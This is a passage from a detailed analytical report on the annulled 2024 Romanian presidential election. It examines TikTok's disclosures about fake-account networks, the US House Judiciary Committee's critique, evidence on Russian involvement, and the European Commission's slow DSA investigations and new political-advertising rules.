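TikTok's statements may be inconsistent with each other. According to SRI, on 28 November, the day after its letter, the company told the authorities about a potential network manipulating opinion "in an electoral context" and about the Sputnik accounts that the letter had left out. It may have learned of the network overnight, but it also publicly repeated its denial of a covert operation on 28 November. On 6 December it said that the networks it had found targeting the elections were small and domestic. On 17 December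 it disclosed the one in Turkey.

None of these is a direct contradiction, because TikTok nearly always added "to date" or "so far", but its early denials became less credible over time.

### The House Judiciary Committee's report

One of those denials reappears in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report of 3 February from the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee. The report draws on documents the committee subpoenaed from technology companies, including TikTok's 7 December 2024 reply to the Commission. In that reply, TikTok wrote that it had found no sign of 25,000 accounts working together for Georgescu, and that nobody had shown it any. In a further reply on 13 December, it listed three covert operations in the election period, none run from Russia and only one promoting Georgescu.

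The committee argues from this that TikTok's records undermine the claim of Russian interference, and that the real interference came from Brussels. It says the Commission regularly interferes in national elections and took its "most aggressive censorship steps" over Romania.

The documents are valuable, but the argument is flawed because both replies predate TikTok's disclosure of the Turkish network, which the committee does not mention when it discusses the denial. By January, TikTok had removed more fake accounts from that network alone than the 25,000 for which it had seen no evidence. This doesn't prove SRI right, because the two networks may not be the same. The network SRI described supposedly belonged to Georgescu's campaign, while the one TikTok removed mainly promoted AUR. Prosecutors also count the 25,000 accounts separately from a network they trace to Turkey. But the December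 replies were not TikTok's final position on large-scale fake activity.

The committee also calls the 25,000 accounts the key allegation of Russian interference. SRI's note presents them as evidence of coordination but doesn't say that Russia ran them, so refuting the number wouldn't show whether Russia interfered. Similarly, the committee's statement that another Romanian party funded "the alleged Russian interference campaign" applies only to the FameUp videos.

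Its claims about the Romanian authorities are better supported. TikTok complained to the Commission about their "very informal approach" to removals and about a request to take down content because it was disrespectful to the Social Democrats. Between the first round and the annulment, regulators told TikTok to remove all material containing images of Georgescu, who was then a candidate in the runoff. TikTok rightly refused to remove private citizens' posts. Anyone who wants platforms to obey electoral authorities more quickly has to account for that order.

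The evidence against the Commission is weaker. The committee cites the round table of 29 November, the requests for information and the proceedings, all of which came after Georgescu had won the first round. It also reports that TikTok told the Commission it would restrict content using the words "coup" and "war" for 60 days. That does real harm to political speech, and Commission pressure may well have contributed to it. But the Constitutional Court had already annulled the vote, so the restriction can't have affected its result. The committee also objects to the fact-checking group Funky Citizens, which flagged at least 334 videos and copied the Commission on its reports. TikTok itself chose the group as its partner for its election campaign on digital literacy.

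Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called the allegations "pure nonsense" (Nuttall, 2026, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*). President Nicușor Dan replied on Facebook that TikTok itself had admitted finding several hidden networks, and that the court had relied on unequal treatment of candidates and undeclared campaign funding. Both points are sound. As evidence of Russia's role, he cited official NATO, EU and British reports on its involvement in European elections, but these support a much more general claim than the one in dispute. George Simion, AUR's leader, demanded early parliamentary elections (Ernst, 2026, *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections*). Euronews's fact-checking column, The Cube, addressed the committee's wider charge of a decade-long campaign to censor Americans. TikTok's own dates are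 the best check on the narrower matter of the 25,000 accounts.

### Was Russia behind it?

The declassified documents suggest Russian involvement but don't directly attribute the campaign to Russia. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* notes that one document raises the possibility of a "state actor" and that the agencies also suspected a highly skilled marketing firm. Even Veridica's *It's official*, an opinion piece whose full headline says the campaign has Russia written all over it, acknowledges that the documents don't name the state. It bases its case on similarities to earlier Russian operations. *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania's Far-Right Candidate* (Šlerka and Stănoiu, 2024) identifies one of these as a campaign in Ukraine that also used small influencers. This similarity is weak evidence of Russian involvement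 because any advertiser can hire small influencers through an app.

The technical evidence points in several directions. According to leaked case documents that Šlerka describes, whoever ran the comment network from Turkey registered its accounts with addresses from the Russian email service rambler.ru. This may suggest a Russian link, but people outside Russia can also use the service. Another lead goes to Kyiv. SRI named FA Agency, a supposedly South African firm that offered influencers 1,000 euros to share a video. Le Monde traced the firm to a gambling-marketing group, and VIGINUM found technical links between that group and Zlodei, a Ukrainian advertising company whose head has publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. VIGINUM concluded in February 2025 that the sponsor of the pro-Georgescu campaign remained unknown.

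Domestic interests were also involved. Šlerka and Stănoiu found 18 websites linked to AUR that promoted Georgescu through Facebook advertising, and AUR-affiliated sites spent 46,000 euros on him between 26 November and 2 December. This spending came after the first round, so it doesn't explain his win, but it does show that a Romanian party had a stake in the same two causes the Turkish network promoted.

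Prosecutors have made the most serious allegations, which go beyond anything in the 2024 notes. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said Russia had orchestrated a large-scale hybrid war against the election, using bots and trolls among other means. He had just indicted Georgescu and the mercenary Horațiu Potra for offences against the constitutional order. Romania Insider's *Romania’s general prosecutor points to early connections between Russia and Horațiu Potra* (2025) reports that a week later he dated the two men's connections to autumn 2021 and alleged that Georgescu had ties to Moscow through Potra. Even if proven, a link between Georgescu and Moscow would not show who ordered the TikTok comments.

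Pro-Russian activity after the first round is easier to find, but it is weaker evidence that the first round was manipulated. Luca cites an April 2025 HotNews investigation, which reported that accounts that had promoted Georgescu switched to praising Vladimir Putin. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) describes a pro-Russian network of 215 accounts that attacked the repeat election, but the network became active only in December 2024, too late to affect the first round.

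### Did the feed favour Georgescu, and did it change the result?

SRI accuses TikTok of classing posts from the pro-Georgescu network as entertainment, and so letting them spread freely while filtering other candidates' political posts out of the feed. TikTok categorically denies treating Georgescu's account differently. Both could be true if TikTok labelled his own account correctly but missed the accounts around it. In that case, he would have benefited from a gap in enforcement rather than a built-in bias in the software.

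Šlerka, citing DFRLab, reports that Georgescu's TikTok following grew from about 20,000 at the start of November to more than 540,000 at the end, though he posted 29% fewer videos than in October. The final total includes followers gained in the week after his first-round win, when many Romanians were looking him up. VIGINUM reports a smaller increase, but its figure is more useful because it covers only the two weeks up to the vote. His followers and views tripled between 10 and 24 November.

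Studies of what users saw have similar limits. Global Witness, whose test accounts had received more Georgescu than Lasconi content, also commissioned a Survation poll of TikTok users aged 18 to 35. About 73% said they had seen content about Georgescu often or very often before the election, whether or not they followed him. The poll relied on memory and excluded older users. BROD, a Bulgarian-Romanian research group, could not recover deleted posts or analyse sound and images in detail for its social media analysis *Undermining democracy* (2024), which is a serious limitation when studying a video platform.

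Evidence about TikTok's enforcement is more direct. On 27 November 2024 Democracy Reporting International listed 66 accounts that used Georgescu's image or campaign logo and showed signs of impersonation, coordination or fake engagement (*Manufactured Support*). The group's *Skirting the Rules* identifies 49 paid advertisements for him that reached 300,000 users, mainly Romanians abroad. TikTok's own policy banned all of them. Its *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* reports 323 more suspicious accounts, found in the five weeks before the May 2025 vote. The group found these accounts and advertisements with far less data than TikTok has, which suggests that TikTok could have found them too.

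There is much less evidence of the campaign's effect on Georgescu's vote. SRI says flatly that the campaign "managed to ensure his victory", and cites polls that put him below 1% at the start of November, at 6.2% by 20 November and at 10.6% a day later. The timing fits an online campaign that took off on 11 November, but it would also fit a late surge among voters fed up with every party they knew. Šlerka leans towards something like the second explanation, and cites a 2024 survey in which up to 90% of Romanians aged 18 to 35 considered politicians dishonest.

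In the official count, Georgescu finished 3.79 percentage points, or about 350,000 votes, ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. For manipulation to have put Georgescu in the second round, it would have had to bring him roughly one in six of his voters, assuming they would otherwise have stayed at home. The share would be smaller if some would otherwise have backed Lasconi or Ciolacu. That is not implausible for an app with more than eight million Romanian users, but neither SRI nor the Constitutional Court estimated how many votes, if any, manipulation won him.

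## The open investigation and the EU's new rules, 2025 to 2026

By 5 December 2026, almost two years after opening the election case against TikTok, the Commission had announced no preliminary findings, commitments or decision in it. The Commission's round-up of November's digital news opened with a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA (European Commission, 2026), but that finding came from a different investigation, which the Commission had opened ten months before the Romanian one. The day after the finding, Veridica's *Breaking Fake News*, a television programme on disinformation, noted that the election case still had no result.

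### TikTok's preparations for the repeat election

According to Romania Insider's *TikTok established task force on presidential elections in Romania, EU Commissioner said* (2025), Virkkunen told the Parliament's internal market committee on 7 April 2025, about four weeks before Romania voted again, that TikTok had improved its detection and labelling of political accounts and added more Romanian-language experts. She said it had also put another 120 experts on its Romanian election task force, working mainly on covert influence campaigns and advertising.

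The 120 experts were probably not new, because TikTok had already said in its statement of 6 December 2024 that it was adding more than 120 specialists to that task force. *TikTok reports intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania* (Ernst, 2025) lists 99 Romanian-speaking moderators, only four more than TikTok had reported in December.

Other measures were new. On 24 April, TikTok (2025) announced an in-app Election Center that pointed users to the electoral authority's website, and a media literacy campaign with Romanian news organisations. It also gave more public bodies and local experts access to its dedicated channels for reporting content. This wider access could matter most, because in November 2024 TikTok took nearly 30 hours to act on a removal order. Radu (2025), an Oxford researcher, objected that the Election Center revealed little about what TikTok was doing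 in real time, though an information page for voters was never likely to.

In September, Caroline Greer, who had appeared before MEPs in December 2024, published TikTok's results for the first half of 2025. *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) describes a "Mission Control Centre" for monitoring and a ban on nearly 3,000 accounts that impersonated governments, politicians or parties. TikTok removed 90% of the videos that broke its election rules before anyone had watched them, up 15 percentage points. TikTok's full report adds that it removed 98% more fake accounts than in the previous six months. These totals cover several countries, and the near-doubling in removals may reflect better detection or more fake accounts.

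Democracy Reporting International still easily found hundreds of suspicious accounts before the May vote. The European Parliament's *Inquiry on DSA enforcement* (2025), an MEP's question of 15 May, cites a second Global Witness test. According to the test's title, TikTok's algorithm continued to push several times more far-right content to users. Like the first test, it measured what the feed showed and could not establish why.

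These improvements cannot undo any breach in November 2024. They may shorten the period of a breach, and so reduce a fine, but investigators could also ask why TikTok hadn't made them six months earlier if it was able to make them in April 2025.

### What the Commission has said about its progress

In May 2025 the Commission called the election case a priority, according to The Guardian's *TikTok breached EU advertising transparency laws, commission says* (2025). Eight months later, Ursula von der Leyen answered a letter from Dan Barna and Vlad Voiculescu, MEPs from Elena Lasconi's party, the Save Romania Union. She wrote that the investigation was still open and that the Commission was collecting facts and data from all the parties and reviewing the evidence.

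In von der Leyen's reply, Lupășteanu reports in *European Commission confirms investigation into Romania's elections and TikTok's interference is still open* (2026), she said the Commission had extended its retention order, which originally ended in March, to cover the votes of 4 and 18 May 2025. Investigators can therefore compare how TikTok handled the 2024 and 2025 campaigns. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that von der Leyen also cited a stress test ANCOM held in March 2025, in which platforms could try out their preparations.

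The two MEPs weren't satisfied. Barna saw a systemic flaw in a procedure that was still gathering data in 2026 about votes in 2024 and 2025, and called for rapid reaction instead of findings after the fact. Voiculescu said that democracy could not be defended "with the speed of administrative correspondence". They asked for both rapid sanctions and preventive measures. Interim measures during a campaign might protect an election, which a fine imposed afterwards can't, but the Commission would need its evidence before the campaign ended.

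On 4 February 2026, the day after the US House Judiciary Committee published its report, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called TikTok "extremely cooperative" in the investigation. He added that the company had taken a number of measures (Landauro, 2026, *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says*). Cooperation of this sort means answering questions and handing over documents. It shows little about whether TikTok took enough care in 2024, and on 6 February the Commission issued preliminary findings against the company in another case.

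Regnier gave his fullest account to Romanian journalists in Brussels on 8 October. Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission could not open a case overnight because it first had to analyse the Romanian evidence and question TikTok, which was essentially its role. He said that Romania runs its own elections and that the Commission has no interest in who wins them, as long as the result reflects the citizens' choice and no technology executive has intervened out of personal preference.

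The need for evidence explains the start of the case better than it explains the case's length. The Commission opened proceedings 23 days after the first round and has since had nearly two years to gather evidence. The reference to executives also fits this case poorly, because the case concerns both outsiders' manipulation of TikTok and the company's precautions against it.

Perhaps more importantly, he said that every election in Europe now contributes to the investigation, since each can provide further evidence of how TikTok behaves. The extra evidence should strengthen the eventual findings, but a case that draws on every election has no obvious end point. He also said that the Commission now had a "working framework" with TikTok and was asking it for a lot of evidence. The phrase could describe anything from a schedule for document requests to early talks about a settlement. Costache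 (2026), in *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*, notes that Regnier gave no details of the checks under way.

### The cases that advanced

The election case was the Commission's third DSA investigation of TikTok (Fortune, 2024). The second, on TikTok Lite, ended within months with commitments from TikTok. The first, opened on 19 February 2024, covers several issues and accounts for most of the recent news about TikTok and the DSA.

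| Case | Opened | Latest step | Months to that step | What it says about the recommender system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: advertising repository | February 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 December 2025 | 21 | Nothing |
| TikTok: addictive design | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 | 23 | Highly personalised recommendations help keep people scrolling compulsively |
| TikTok: minors' accounts | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 24 July 2026 | 29 | The feed can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user |
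| TikTok: "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | 32 | The feed serves ever more of what a user has watched, even on sensitive topics |
| X: verification, advertising, data access | December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | About 24 | Nothing |
| TikTok: elections | December 2024 | Still under investigation | 23 so far | No findings yet |

The advertising strand is the most directly useful in elections. TikTok must keep a public repository of the advertisements it runs, and in May 2025 the Commission preliminarily found it inadequate. TikTok then promised to show each advertisement in full with its links, add it within 24 hours, and disclose the targeting criteria and the age, gender and country of the people reached, according to ANCOM's *European Commission issues a fine of €120 million to X*. It had between two and twelve months to deliver, depending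 on the measure. A better repository would help researchers find banned political advertisements like the 49 for Georgescu, but it would not reveal undeclared payments to influencers.

The addictive design findings are more useful as a guide to how the Commission judges whether a company has taken enough care. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults TikTok for disregarding warning signs, such as how long minors use the app at night, and for relying on screen-time tools that people can easily dismiss. Albert had asked where the Commission could lawfully draw the line on diligence. These findings suggest that it could identify the warning signs a company had, then test whether the company's remedies worked. In the election case, the equivalent signs might be bursts of identical comments, or thousands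 of accounts with three followers each.

The findings on minors' accounts only partly concern the feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) says that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the feed.

The rabbit-hole findings are the closest to the Romanian case and the easiest to confuse with it. According to EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to rely less on viewing time and more on the preferences users state. It considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. But a rabbit hole forms when someone's past viewing narrows their own feed, while in Romania the suspicion is that fake accounts changed what other people saw. Fixing rabbit holes would not necessarily make TikTok less vulnerable to that kind of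 manipulation.

None of these steps decides the election case. EUalive reports that TikTok has called earlier preliminary findings "categorically false" and plans to contest them. It also reports that the Commission has not yet fined TikTok under the DSA.

The Commission took about two years from opening its case against X to fining the company. This was the Commission's first non-compliance decision against any platform, and the breaches were comparatively easy to prove. For example, anyone could buy X's blue verification mark and see that X did not properly check their identity. The investigation of X's recommender system, also opened in December 2023, was still going in January 2026, when the Commission extended it (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*).

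By these standards the election case isn't unusually slow. If it took as long as the rabbit-hole strand, preliminary findings would arrive around September 2027.

### Parliament asks for speed and openness

On 15 September 2026, the European Parliament adopted a report from its special committee on the European Democracy Shield by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania* (2026). Point 26 of the report calls on the Commission to finish the TikTok investigation rapidly.

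Agerpres' *Nathalie Loiseau/anularea alegerilor din România* (2026) quotes point 26 as describing an investigation of TikTok's compliance "in relation to foreign interference" in the Romanian election. This wording is looser than the Commission's own and treats the interference as established.

Nathalie Loiseau, the French liberal who chairs the committee, made a different complaint. She said the Commission should tell the public and the Parliament if it knows of changes to an algorithm, or of bad conduct that a platform has failed to correct, rather than keep the discussion between private companies and Brussels bureaucrats. She compared the case to a food safety scandal, which the Commission would announce within minutes so that nobody was poisoned.

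The comparison is imperfect because a food warning protects people who might eat the product today, whereas publishing an unfinished case file about 2024 could prejudice TikTok's defence and show future manipulators which tactics went undetected. The Commission could still disclose a good deal without causing either problem. It has praised TikTok's "measures" without publishing an assessment of whether they worked, so Romanian voters had to take their effectiveness on trust throughout a second election.

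Tomas Tobé, the Swedish conservative who drafted the report, declined to suggest a deadline. He worried that the Commission might give in to political pressure from outside Europe not to enforce the DSA fully. An unexplained delay makes that suspicion hard to dispel, even if the volume of evidence is the only cause.

### Political advertising on a platform that bans it

The second part of the case concerns paid political content, an area where EU law has changed since 2024. TikTok still bans political advertisements, "politically branded content" and campaign fundraising. It says this balances political discussion with protecting an app that people use mainly for entertainment. It has not signed up to any of the political advertising measures in the EU's disinformation code.

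Paid influencers exposed a built-in weakness in the rule, which Eunews (2024) called clear. An influencer who declares a political payment loses the video but could probably keep it by hiding the payment, so the rule rewards concealment unless TikTok can detect payments made outside the platform.

Most of the EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers, in any medium, messages that political actors place or pay for and other paid messages designed to influence a vote. Each must carry a label identifying it as political advertising, naming the sponsor, and showing which election it concerns and whether it was targeted. An accompanying notice must give the amount spent and the source of the money. Online targeting with personal data requires the person's explicit consent, and advertisers may not profile people by sensitive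 traits such as ethnicity or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before a vote. Unpaid opinions expressed in a personal capacity are exempt.

If the regulation had applied in 2024, it would have addressed only some of the activity. Labels on the FameUp influencer videos would have had to name the National Liberals, who paid for them. Accounts could still have written Georgescu's name underneath, but viewers would have known that a rival had paid for the video. Bogdan Peșchir's virtual gifts are a harder case, because a lawyer would have to show that they were payment for political messages and not generosity towards people he agreed with. The regulation would have done least about the comments run from Turkey, because someone paying for thousands of fake accounts would not label them.

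The regulation also makes undeclared influencer deals more tempting. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU when the regulation took effect, complaining of legal uncertainty. TikTok had already banned it, so candidates who want to pay for reach on a big platform have few open ways to do so.

### The Democracy Shield

The Commission has turned to coordination between authorities to deal with undeclared manipulation. On 12 November 2025 it presented the European Democracy Shield, a package of measures to protect elections, the media and public debate. As part of it, the Commission is preparing a DSA incidents and crisis protocol that would set out how regulators work together when large-scale manipulation crosses borders. Romania had this problem in 2024, when accounts abroad appeared to target its diaspora.

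The package also created a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which started work on 24 February 2026. Mediafax describes the centre's job as pooling information and expertise from member states and EU institutions, developing early warning systems and coordinating responses.

The delays of 2024 suggest that such a centre could help, for example by pressing Romania to hold its round table with the platforms before the vote. But the best evidence of fake engagement was on TikTok's servers, and TikTok says it found the largest network only in December. Faster sharing between authorities would not by itself have given them that evidence. The Shield doesn't replace platforms' duties under Articles 34 and 35, and its early warnings will depend partly on how well platforms perform them.

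### Who should judge political content?

Critics who fear official control of political speech have the opposite worry from Barna and Voiculescu. They think a Commission that can act within days of a suspicious vote could also pressure platforms while voters are still deciding. The House Judiciary Committee makes the best-known version of this case. Its account of events in Romania has serious gaps, but the argument doesn't depend on that account. A platform risks a heavy fine if it does too little about election risks, but usually only annoys a user if it deletes a lawful video. Deleting is therefore the safer choice when there is no clear standard for how much a platform must do.

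TikTok's 60-day restriction on posts about a "coup" shows that the danger is real, as do Romanian regulators' demands for the removal of every image of Georgescu. Those demands came from a national authority, and the Commission says responsibility for elections belongs with national authorities.

The Commission replies that the DSA concerns how a service works. Pingen notes that in November 2025 the board of national regulators, in its first annual report on systemic risks, stressed design and large-scale effects over individual pieces of content. This is a good answer for fake engagement, because TikTok can ignore 100 purchased likes when it ranks a video, and doing so silences no one. It is less convincing for paid content, where enforcement usually does mean taking down a political video, and somebody has to decide whether the speaker was paid or posted out of enthusiasm.

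Regnier made the Commission's neutrality a little harder to defend in October, when he said it doesn't care who wins elections but would, of course, prefer a European party.
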